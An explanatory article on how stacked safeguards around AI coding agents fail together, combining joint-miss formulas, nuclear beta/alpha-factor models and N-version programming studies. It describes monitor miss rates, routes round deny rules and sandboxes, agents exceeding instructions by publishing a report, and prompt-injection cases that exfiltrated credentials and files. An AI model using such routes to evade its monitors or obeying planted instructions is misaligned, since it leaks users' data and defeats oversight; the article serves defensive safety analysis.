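# How correlated are the failures of stacked safeguards around AI agents?

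## What does it mean for an agent's safeguards to fail together?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and send requests over a network. One wrong command can delete a database or publish a password, so developers place several safeguards, or layers, between the agent and the things it could damage. Tool code is the ordinary software that checks the arguments of the agent's requests and carries them out. A permission check is a rule or a prompt that determines whether a requested action may go ahead. A model monitor is a language model that reads the action and returns a verdict. A sandbox restricts which files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach.

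A layer misses when it fails to stop a harmful action. Damage occurs only when there is a joint miss, meaning that every layer fails to stop the same action. Individual miss rates are therefore little help in judging a stack unless we also know how often the layers miss the same actions.

### One upload, four layers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a small incident inside the company, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. After an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, the agent's fallback was to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Suppose the agent used the shell command `gh gist create --public report.md`, which posts a file to GitHub's public snippet service.

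Tool code handles the request first. It receives the name of a tool and some arguments, here the text of a command, and can reject a malformed request or a file path outside the permitted folders. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that the software must resolve symbolic links (entries that point to other files) before it checks a path, because a link inside an authorised folder can lead out of it. The agent's choice of tool also determines which layers come next. A guide from the University of Vermont points out that Claude Code's built-in file tools and its shell commands are two paths to the same files, and a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. The upload command is well formed, and tool code has no information about who may read the report, so the request passes to the next layer.

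The permission check compares the text of the command with lists of deny, ask and allow rules, in that order, and applies the first rule that matches. A deny rule for `gh gist *` would stop this upload, but not if the command called the same program by its full path or inside a nested shell. Anthropic warns in its documentation that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". An allow rule left over from earlier work would let the upload through without asking for approval.

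The model monitor has more context. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it can compare a request for an internal upload with a command that publishes to the whole internet. This layer blocked the real fallback. It missed about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though the rate is rough because the sample is small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

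The sandbox is the last layer, and it restricts the running process regardless of the command's text. It can block the process from opening a file or connecting to a host. It has no information about what the user wants, and by default its network proxy checks only the hostname and does not decrypt the traffic. If the developer has allowed GitHub's addresses so that the agent can push code, the sandbox lets the report out too. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com can open this kind of route. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the Claude Code sandbox is also off by default, and if a required package is missing, the program runs commands without the sandbox unless a setting makes it exit instead.

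OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has similar parts in a different arrangement. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that limits what the agent can do and an approval policy for when it must stop and ask. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that replaces the user in approving or denying actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. This agent does not review uploads to addresses inside the boundary. Two products can therefore list the same layers but apply different ones to the same upload.

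### The multiplication argument

People usually justify stacking safeguards by multiplying their miss rates. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, then 1% of harmful actions (10% of 10%) get past both. A third such layer would reduce that to 0.1%. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) applies this calculation to measured rates. A rule layer (a fixed set of hand-written patterns) that misses 13.4% of harmful actions and a model monitor that misses 10.5% would both miss about 1.4% if their misses were independent.

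Two safeguards fail independently only if knowing that one missed an action does not change the odds that the other missed it too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple case where this condition does not hold. If a filter on a model's input cannot parse transliterated Telugu, a filter on its output cannot parse it either, so multiplying their miss rates from English tests gives the wrong combined miss rate for an Indian deployment.

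An exact formula replaces the product. Write p₁ and p₂ for the miss rates of two layers and φ for the correlation between their misses on the same cases, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means identical misses. Then:

joint miss rate = p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The formula follows from scoring each harmful action 1 for a layer that misses it and 0 for a layer that stops it. The joint miss rate is the average product of the two layers' scores. For any two quantities, the average product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is the correlation φ times the two standard deviations. A 0-or-1 score with average p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), which gives the formula's second term. The derivation assumes nothing about how the layers work. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies the formula to defences against jailbreaks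 (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and identifies the multiplication argument as the special case φ = 0.

With both miss rates at 10%, the square root is 0.09 and the formula shrinks to 0.01 + 0.09φ.

| φ | Joint miss rate | Misses per 10,000 harmful actions | Share of one layer's misses that the other stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 90% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 487 | 51% |
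| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 0% |

The middle value is realistic because Yang found a median correlation of 0.43 between pairs of model monitors, counting an escalation to a human as a miss.

At φ = 0.43, the added layer still halves the share of harmful actions that get through, from 10% to 4.9%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that another layer helps whenever it stops anything the existing one lets through. But a developer who multiplied the two layers' miss rates would overestimate the benefit, expecting 100 misses in 10,000 harmful actions and getting nearly five times as many.

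For a given φ, assuming that layers fail independently underestimates their joint miss rate by a larger factor as the layers improve. If two layers each miss 1% and fail independently, both miss 0.01% of the time. With φ = 0.43, both miss about 0.44% of the time, or about 44 times as often. The factor grows because the independent estimate falls with the square of the miss rate, while the correlation term falls only in proportion to it.

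All of this assumes that either layer can block an action by itself. The monitor in Claude Code has two stages, and neither can do so alone. A quick filter flags suspicious actions, then a slower check reviews only those and may release them. Anthropic reports that the slower check raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17% and lowered the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%.

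A low φ also needs careful reading when two layers have different miss rates, because φ then cannot reach 1. Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts, and tried the same commands on its monitor. The testers approved 910, the monitor allowed 116, and the published overlaps imply that 110 got past both. If the two layers had failed independently, about 100 would have. With these miss rates, φ would be only 0.14 even if the testers had approved every command the monitor allowed. The actual φ is roughly 0.09, which would look like near-independence to a reader who assumed a maximum of 1. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor let through.

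The formula is also limited because it describes two layers that judge the same input side by side, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that a deployed stack runs them in sequence. In Claude Code, edits to files inside the project and commands that match a narrow allow rule never reach the monitor, so its miss rate for those actions is 100%, even if it scores well when tested alone. Anthropic's auto mode, in which the monitor replaces the user's approvals, does set aside allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, because they would otherwise keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the monitor.

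### Common causes, cascades and coincidences

φ measures how far misses overlap and carries no information about why. Safety engineers separate several explanations. The car-safety standard ISO 26262, in the wording that Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* reproduces, defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more elements "resulting from a single specific event or root cause". In a cascade, by contrast, the failure of one element makes another fail. The standard treats both as dependent failures and keeps them apart by definition. (Reliability engineers size the shared part with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its twins.)

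A red-team exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows how a common cause can defeat more than one of an agent's safeguards. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included reading a file of cloud credentials and posting the contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran it 25 times, and the agent completed the theft 24 times. The monitor relies on the user's intent, and the user had entered the instruction. Any permission prompt would have gone to the same deceived employee, so one deception is enough to defeat both layers. Their reliance on the user is the coupling factor, the shared property that lets one cause defeat them all.

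Anthropic concluded that only the environment could prevent the harm in this case, with a network boundary that blocks the upload whatever its purpose and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach. The sandbox was therefore a single point of failure for this action, meaning that it had no backup and its failure alone would be enough for the harm to happen. A component can be a single point of failure even if it never fails. The same four layers may give several chances to stop one action and only one chance to stop another.

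Common-mode failure, which Arteris' *The Top 35 ISO 26262 acronyms and abbreviations* lists as a type of common-cause failure, occurs when layers fail in the same way. Shared configuration can cause this. For example, when a sandboxed command in Claude Code needs a new host, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", and the program saves a single allow rule. The permission check applies that rule to the built-in web-fetch tool, and the sandbox's proxy applies it to shell commands. If the user approves the wrong host, both layers allow access to it.

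A cascade is also possible in Claude Code. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule that matches the command approves this retry without a prompt. An overly broad allow rule is therefore a failure of the permission check that also lets the command run outside the sandbox. A setting turns the retry off. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no outside process could grant an exception.

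Safeguards can also fail together by coincidence. For example, a deny rule against `curl`, a common upload program, might fail because the agent calls the program by its full path, while the monitor passes the same upload because it wrongly takes an old "go ahead" from the user to cover it. These two errors are unrelated. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions will still both miss one in a hundred, and the multiplication argument already counts those misses. A single joint miss is therefore poor evidence of a shared cause. A joint miss rate above the product of the individual miss rates, over many cases, does need an explanation, but even then the cause may be that some actions are hard for any check to recognise.

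The distinctions matter for repairs. A more accurate monitor makes coincidences rarer and does nothing about an allow rule that switches off the sandbox.

### Same designers, same model family

Safeguard layers in agent products often have the same designers. A single team may write the tool code, the permission rules and the sandbox's configuration, and these layers can rest on the same assumptions about what could go wrong even if they share no code. A fault in Claude Cowork began with such an assumption. Anthropic had thought of its list of permitted network addresses as a list of safe destinations, but the list included Anthropic's own servers. Instructions hidden in a workspace file got the agent to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company wrote. When it reviewed its products, it found that mature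 components had held while its own additions exposed flaws. This is evidence that a team's new code is weak, but showing correlation would require evidence that several layers by the same team are weak in the same places.

The other is the model family, meaning models from one developer that share much of their training data and methods. If an agent misjudges a command because of something in its training, a monitor from the same family may misjudge it too. As first described, Claude Code's monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and checked the actions of a Claude agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the Codex reviewer as "itself a Codex agent" with a narrower job. Nuclear regulators have long worried about a similar arrangement. *Item C-13*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of safety concerns, first covered identical components under identical conditions and grew to include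 the use of the same sensors for both control and protection.

Safeguards can have one of these two kinds of sharing without the other. A team can buy its monitor from another developer and still write every rule itself, and a safeguard that is just a list of text patterns doesn't belong to any model family.

Developers can also remove some sources of correlation without changing the model. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the monitor's input so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes tool outputs, which could contain text planted by an attacker, and a separate probe scans those outputs before the agent reads them. Anthropic writes that the probe and the monitor "compound", and that getting past both is significantly harder than getting past either alone. That can be true at almost any correlation. For example, at φ = 0.43, two layers that each miss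 10% are about twice as hard to pass as one. Multiplying their miss rates requires a much stronger assumption, φ = 0, and trimming the monitor's input does not change the training it shares with the agent.

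## How do reliability engineers quantify failures with a shared cause?

A nuclear reactor has several pumps or generators for the same emergency job, but they share causes of failure, so they fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would suggest. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023) reports that plant risk studies identified these common-cause failures as the main reason redundant systems were unavailable. The nuclear industry's first formula for them, the beta factor model, dates from 1974. It became the usual choice in other industries too because IEC 61508, a safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in any industry, recommends it. The review found 20 versions of the model.

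Reliability engineers divide a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those it shares with identical components, then estimate the shared part separately.

### Counting common-cause events

Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause events for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the NRC's handbook for its analysts, plants send failure data to an industry institute, and the laboratory reviews those data alongside the plants' reports to the regulator. An event counts if redundant components in one reactor unit fail together from the same cause. Analysts also record how many components failed. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 164 events for 1997–2001, including 25 in which the whole group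 of redundant components failed.

An analyst who knows that several relief valves draw on one power supply should add that supply to the plant's risk model as a separate component. The statistical parameters are only for dependencies that aren't modelled explicitly. Many of these are organisational. NRC's handbook describes common-cause analysis as the main way a plant risk model accounts for poor maintenance or management, however roughly.

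The number of failures depends heavily on how a failure is defined. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, note that 53 of the 164 events from 2006 to 2020 (a different period with the same total) involved a setting that had drifted out of tolerance. They suspect that these components would still have worked. If so, about a third of the events should not be counted as failures. Measurements of agent safeguards depend on similar choices, such as whether to count an action as missed when a monitor refers it to a human.

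### Groups, causes and coupling factors

Analysts begin by identifying a common-cause component group, a set of components that one cause could plausibly disable, usually because they are alike in function, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The US standard for plant risk models lists four coupling factors to consider: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. But NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* acknowledges that analysts have no guidance on how to weigh these factors. For example, there is no rule for when two similar pumps from different manufacturers should no longer be grouped together.

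Which components analysts group together when they estimate shared-cause failures depends largely on the available data. They normally group redundant components within one system because the database is organized that way. They also group generators for which they use the same failure statistics, even when the makers differ. As NRC puts it, "A different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design." Generators that differ in design may still stand in similar rooms and follow the same maintenance schedule. Analysts usually leave a backup generator with its own failure statistics out of the group, although NRC expects it to share some of those factors and accepts that leaving it out understates the risk.

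Different types of equipment can share a part that is easy to overlook. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing that seals a pump's shaft failed in both motor-driven and steam-turbine-driven emergency feedwater pumps. NRC nevertheless advises analysts not to model such shared parts explicitly but to treat the omission as an uncertainty, because the few events on record would give very uncertain numbers.

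Once the group is set, the analyst looks for the root cause and the coupling factor. Wishart and colleagues repeat an example from the guide to the nuclear database, in which a pump fails because the air around it is too humid. Humidity is only the proximate cause, the condition that someone can readily identify. A steam leak made the room humid, and maintenance workers had left the pump's control cabinet badly sealed. A second pump fails too only if something connects it to the same problem, such as a shared room or a maintenance crew that serviced both cabinets. That connection is the coupling factor, and engineers can address it by moving one of the pumps, as well as fixing the leak.

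Each event in the database gets a single cause code, usually for the proximate cause, because plants often file their reports before they have found the root cause. When the laboratory compared 16 causes with 11 coupling factors across 434 events, it found no one-to-one match. The same cause can reach several components by different routes, and different causes can share a route. The codes are also sometimes inconsistent. One event is coded as a construction or installation error in the common-cause record but as an inadequate procedure in the records of the two individual failures.

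### The beta factor

Write p for the chance that a component fails when needed, and β for the share of its failures that come from a shared cause. The beta factor model has one strong simplification: a shared cause disables every component in the group. A component's failure probability then splits into two parts:

p = (1−β)p + βp

Two redundant channels both fail if the shared cause strikes, or if each fails for its own reasons. The first has probability βp. The second has probability (1−β)p for each channel, and since these failures are independent, we can multiply them. Ignoring the tiny chance that both things happen at once:

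P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both channels fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would give 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of about eleven. Adding a third channel changes the second term from a square to a cube but leaves the first term unchanged.

| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 |
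|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |

Adding a third channel removes about 7% of the remaining risk, and no number of further channels can bring it below βp, which is 0.001. Three of these channels protect about as well as one and a half independent ones would. Halving β to 0.05 reduces the risk much more than adding a third channel does. Two channels then fail together with probability 0.0006, compared with about 0.001 for three channels at the original β.

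For two identical components that rarely fail, β nearly equals the miss correlation φ, which is 0.099 in this example. The difference between them grows as p increases. β also has a causal meaning that φ lacks.

### Groups of three or more

The model assumes that a shared cause disables every component. This simplification does no harm with two components, but with three it ignores causes that disable only two. Govardhan Rao and colleagues note that the model therefore predicts lower reliability than engineers observe in highly redundant systems.

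The multiple Greek letter model, from 1983, adds a parameter for each further component. In a group of three, β is the chance that the cause of one component's failure also disables at least one other, and γ is the chance that a cause that has disabled two components also disables the third. If each component's total failure probability is p, a particular component fails alone with probability (1−β)p, a particular pair fails from a shared cause with probability ½β(1−γ)p, and all three do so with probability βγp. The pair formula includes a half because each component belongs to two pairs. Setting γ to 1 gives the beta factor model.

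It is hard to estimate β and γ directly from event reports, so analysts usually calculate them from alpha factors, which need only a count. Take all the failure events in groups of a given size, and let n₁ be the number that disabled one component, n₂ the number that disabled two, and so on. Then:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where m is the size of the group. To get the probability Qₖ that a shared cause disables k particular components, the analyst multiplies αₖ by p and divides by the number of sets of k that include a given component. (This version is for plants that stagger their tests, checking the twins at different times.) In a group of three, Q₁ = α₁p, Q₂ = ½α₂p and Q₃ = α₃p. The whole group can fail through three separate failures, through a shared failure of any pair plus a separate failure of the third, or through one shared failure of all three:

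P(all three fail) ≈ Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃

NRC's handbook works this through for three emergency diesel generators, each with a 2.7% chance of failing to keep running when needed. The alpha factors are 0.986, 0.0110 and 0.00348. In other words, of every thousand failure events, about 986 disable one generator, 11 disable two and three or four disable all three. Those last few events matter most:

| Method | Chance that all three generators fail |
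|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1.9 in 100,000 |
| Alpha factors | 12.3 in 100,000 |
| Beta factor alone (β = 0.0145) | 40.6 in 100,000 |

Assuming independence understates the risk by a factor of more than six, even though fewer than 1.5% of events involve more than one generator. The α₃ term contributes about three quarters of the total. Using the beta factor alone overstates the risk by a factor of about three, because it assumes every shared cause disables all three generators, whereas γ for these generators is only 0.24.

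The same parameters explain why NRC does not accept passed tests on the other generators as a reason to reduce the common-cause estimate after one fails. Plant owners often run these tests and argue that the results show the cause was not shared. Once generator A has failed, the formula gives a chance of about 0.4% that common-cause failures also take out the rest of the group, some 37 times higher than before the failure. Even at that higher risk, the others would pass their test nearly every time, so a pass is expected whether or not the plant has a maintenance problem that could spread.

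### Published values and a shrinking record

The values for real equipment are mostly small. In a group of two, α₂ equals β under the formula above, so an α₂ of 0.02 means that about 2% of a component's failures have a shared cause.

| Components and failure | Parameter | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three diesel generators fail to keep running | α₂ and α₃ | 0.0110 and 0.00348 | NRC |
| Motor-driven pumps fail to start | α₂ | 0.0107 | Ma and colleagues |
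| All components, all causes | α₂ | 0.0205 | Wishart and colleagues |
| All components, extreme environmental stress | α₂ | 0.219 | Wishart and colleagues |

Estimates of shared-cause failure vary by type of component. Analysts begin with a prior, a starting estimate from a broad pool of events, and update it with the record of the component in question. Ma and colleagues compared one prior for everything with separate priors for five component types. The figures for pumps and generators were 40–70% below the general figure, while the figure for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, was two to three times as high as the general one. This makes sense because a mass of debris can clog several strainers at once.

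Components seem less likely to fail together when they are farther apart. The NRC reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 and found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. As a stopgap, it tells analysts to multiply the usual shared-failure parameters by 0.1 when the components are in different units. The laboratory collected the events unit by unit, so it could easily have missed some that crossed between units.

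Ma and colleagues warn that parameters will become harder to estimate as common-cause events become rarer. They count 32.8 events a year in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Data for some equipment are already scarce. In *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) found only five US plants with more than one turbine-driven pump in the auxiliary feedwater system. Between 2006 and 2020, those pumps had no common-cause failures and at most one independent failure of each type, so their published parameters come almost entirely from the prior.

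### Scoring β from a checklist

Engineers without a failure database can estimate β from the design. Under IEC 61508, an assessor scores a system on a checklist that includes the separation and diversity of its channels, the competence of the staff and the analysis behind the design. A system with better defences gets a lower β. Govardhan Rao and colleagues describe three later methods that are based on the standard and use 13 factors. Other checklists use eight or 19.

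The standard also gives credit for diagnostic tests. It divides dangerous failures into those that the tests detect, with rate λ_DD, and those that they don't, with rate λ_DU, and gives each its own beta factor:

shared failure rate = λ_DU·β + λ_DD·β_D

Suppose a channel has two undetected and eight detected dangerous failures per million hours. If β = 0.1 for undetected failures and β_D = 0.05 for detected ones, the rate of failures with a shared cause is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 per million hours. β_D can be lower than β because a test may reveal the first failure in time for someone to protect the other channel.

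A checklist makes an assessor look for coupling factors and makes two designs easier to compare. The resulting β is still expert judgement expressed as a number, and an assessor can produce it without observing any joint failures. It also covers only hardware.

### Alpha factors by cause

Ordinary alpha factors average over all causes, so they can be a poor guide to a particular event. If a generator fails after a botched repair, the factors also reflect corrosion, floods and design errors. The nuclear industry has complained that regulators therefore judge a plant partly on causes unrelated to the failure. In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, O'Connor and Mosleh proposed calculating the same ratio separately for each cause, to give a causal alpha factor for each. The average of these factors, weighted by each cause's share of all failures, is the ordinary alpha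 factor.

Two reviews from July 2026 reach similar conclusions about using estimates broken down by cause. Ma and colleagues, whose team includes NRC staff, report that the starting estimates for environmental causes are two to three times the general ones, and those for design causes are 40–80% higher. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 0.0107 overall but 0.0152 for design, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for the environment. Still, they prefer estimates by component type, because the estimates by cause mix data from dissimilar equipment and the cause codes often don't match the deficiencies that regulators are judging.

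Wishart and colleagues, who work for the power industry's research institute and the reactor maker Westinghouse, are harsher. They would treat any entry with an error factor (roughly the ratio of the upper bound to the median) above 20 as undetermined. About a quarter of the entries in the causal dataset exceed that threshold, and 5% have an error factor above 10,000. Some differences between causes may also come from how analysts record them. The "unknown" code covers two common-cause events and about 438 independent failures, which makes unknown causes look remarkably unlikely to affect several components. A simpler explanation is that analysts work harder to find the cause when several components fail at once.

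NRC's handbook generally advises against causal alpha factors and allows them only for limited checks on how much a result might change. It adds that the parameters come from past failures, so even with better coding, a design flaw that would disable every component but has rarely done so can get a misleadingly low value. The broad finding that environmental causes spread between components more easily than internal wear does is believable, but most of the individual values deserve little trust.

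Extreme environmental stress has an α₂ of 0.219, about ten times the average, and Wishart and colleagues argue that it should not be an alpha factor. When debris blocks a plant's water intake, an outside event challenges the plant and disables its defences together. They would therefore model it as an event with consequences, as analysts already do for fires and floods, rather than as a random component failure that happens to strike several strainers.

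### What carries over to agent safeguards

The search for groups and coupling factors carries over well to AI agents. A developer can take one harmful action, list the layers that could stop it, and check whether each pair shares a designer, a configuration file, a model, or a source of information such as the user's word. The nuclear practice of grouping only similar components within one system should not carry over, because it would put two model monitors together but could miss a permission check and a sandbox that read the same list of approved hosts. NRC says that leaving out links between systems understates the risk, and that it leaves them out largely because the data and models cannot handle them.

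The principle about known dependencies is just as useful. If two layers read the same saved rule, the diagram of the stack should show that rule as a component, like the valves' power supply. Including it in an average correlation instead would hide a fault that someone could find by reading the configuration.

The numbers from reliability engineering do not carry over to safeguards around AI agents. They come from decades of operation with equipment that changes slowly, whereas developers may replace an agent's model or rewrite its permission rules within months. The alpha factor model also gives every component in a group the same failure probability, which makes sense for three diesel generators but very little sense for a rule layer, a model monitor and a sandbox. Unlike pumps, safeguards also face attackers, who can look for an input that defeats two layers at once. Such an attack is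 more like the debris in the water intake than like wear, but attackers can also adapt.

The one direct comparison available so far suggests that borrowed β values would greatly understate how often safeguards fail together. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, the all-cause nuclear β of about 0.02 implies that both would miss 116 in 10,000. The β of 0.1 from the worked example gives 181, and Yang's median correlation of 0.43 gives 487.

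Unlike reactor operators, agent developers do not have to wait years for failures. They can run thousands of recorded harmful actions through every layer and count how often the layers miss the same action. The count is only as good as the selection of actions, but it measures the overlap directly, which no checklist can do.

Digital control systems are the nuclear plant systems most similar to an agent's software safeguards, and they still lack parameters for common-cause failure. Ma and colleagues distinguish two problems that often share a name. In the first, redundant channels run software for the same function and fail together. In the second, one digital system fails and disables several pieces of equipment, perhaps across different plant systems. Regulators' requirements for redundant and diverse designs mainly address the second problem, and Ma and colleagues want analysts to include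 those links explicitly in the plant model instead of using a beta or alpha factor to account for them. For the first problem, NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory in fiscal year 2024 to explore whether operating experience could support any estimate, and the work was still unfinished in July 2026. Wear and humidity affect two pumps at different rates, but two copies of a program contain the same fault from installation and will both fail on any input that triggers it, unless the versions differ where the fault lies.

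## Do separately written programs fail on different inputs?

Since the 1970s, software engineers have tried to avoid identical faults through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority output. The expected benefit is calculated by multiplying the versions' failure rates, just as people multiply the miss rates of stacked safeguards.

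### Twenty-seven student programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Safety-critical systems already used multi-version programming. For example, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 Pascal programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program reads up to 100 radar points, evaluates 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult textbooks but not each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson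 then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from a trusted reference program's.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of the inputs. To find how often several should fail together by chance, Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates to calculate P₀, the probability that no version fails on an input, and P₁, the probability that exactly one does. Then:

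P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

This predicts about 126 joint failures in a million tests (127 as recalculated in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*). The actual number was 1,255, which is 100.51 standard deviations above the prediction. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

Contact between classmates cannot explain the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed, because all of them involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together on 325 inputs, when two would be expected if their failures were independent. The correlation between their failures (φ) is about 0.22.

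More than one student made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and the students forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first.

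A shared fault does not always produce many joint failures, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) also reports apparently unrelated mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, because some special cases cause trouble in several parts of a solution. A reviewer who compares two programs for identical bugs can therefore badly misjudge how often they will fail together.

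### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the result reflected a poor development process. They said that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. They also cited their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams wrote flight control software. Only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

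In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults and had never tested whether the failures were independent. The students in their experiment had also tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and the resulting programs were more reliable than those from the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms, which leaves programmers less freedom.

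Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a later experiment led by NASA, which used a development method close to the one their critics recommended. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes the experiment, in which 60 programmers from four universities wrote 20 versions of an aerospace program. According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA group, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the versions fail independently.

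The critics had a point, because the development process affects how many faults survive. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports about three faults per thousand lines in the student programs and 0.05 in a later flight control experiment with stricter management and much more testing. But testing can also leave a larger proportion of shared faults among those that remain. In a German reactor experiment, 12 of the 104 faults found overall came from the specification, but it accounted for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Programmers and testers who read the same ambiguous sentence can easily misunderstand it in the same way.

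Bishop also raises an objection he calls error masking. If a program's output is "true" when any of several conditions is true, a mistake in one condition affects the output only when all the others are false. If that happens on a share P₀ of inputs (a different P₀ from the one above), and two programs have unrelated internal errors at rates a and b, their visible failure rates are aP₀ and bP₀. Multiplying them gives a predicted joint failure rate of abP₀². The true rate is abP₀, because the same inputs expose both errors. If P₀ is 0.1, the programs fail together ten times as often as predicted.

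The anti-missile program contains many such steps, and Bishop considers it something of a worst case. Masking cannot be the whole explanation, because the NASA programs had little of it and still failed together. But it could easily affect agent safeguards. A list of deny rules blocks a command if any rule matches, so a faulty rule does no harm as long as another rule catches the same command. Two separately written lists with different faulty rules would tend to fail together on the commands that no other rule in either list catches.

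### Difficulty

Knight and Leveson's students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown mathematically that independently written programs will tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion whose version would fail on input x. This is the input's difficulty. Now pick two versions at random. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)², because each has a chance θ(x) of failing and neither author influenced the other. The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

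P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the product of the versions' failure probabilities. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the versions fail together with a higher probability than this product, even if their programmers had no contact or shared training.

Suppose 90% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.01 and the other 10% have a difficulty of 0.5. The mean is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, so multiplying two versions' failure rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.0035. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251, about seven times as high. When one version fails, the probability that the input is a hard one rises from 10% to 85%, which raises the chance that the other version fails from 5.9% to 43%.

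The φ for two such versions is the variance divided by mean × (1 − mean), or 0.39. Yang measured a similar median, 0.43, between pairs of model monitors. A correlation of this size can arise from differences in input difficulty alone, so it does not prove that two monitors share training data or a designer.

Adding versions also helps less when some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs that fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average, with no input causing more than 10% of them to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the spread of difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate takes 17 versions. On inputs where more than half the programs fail, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

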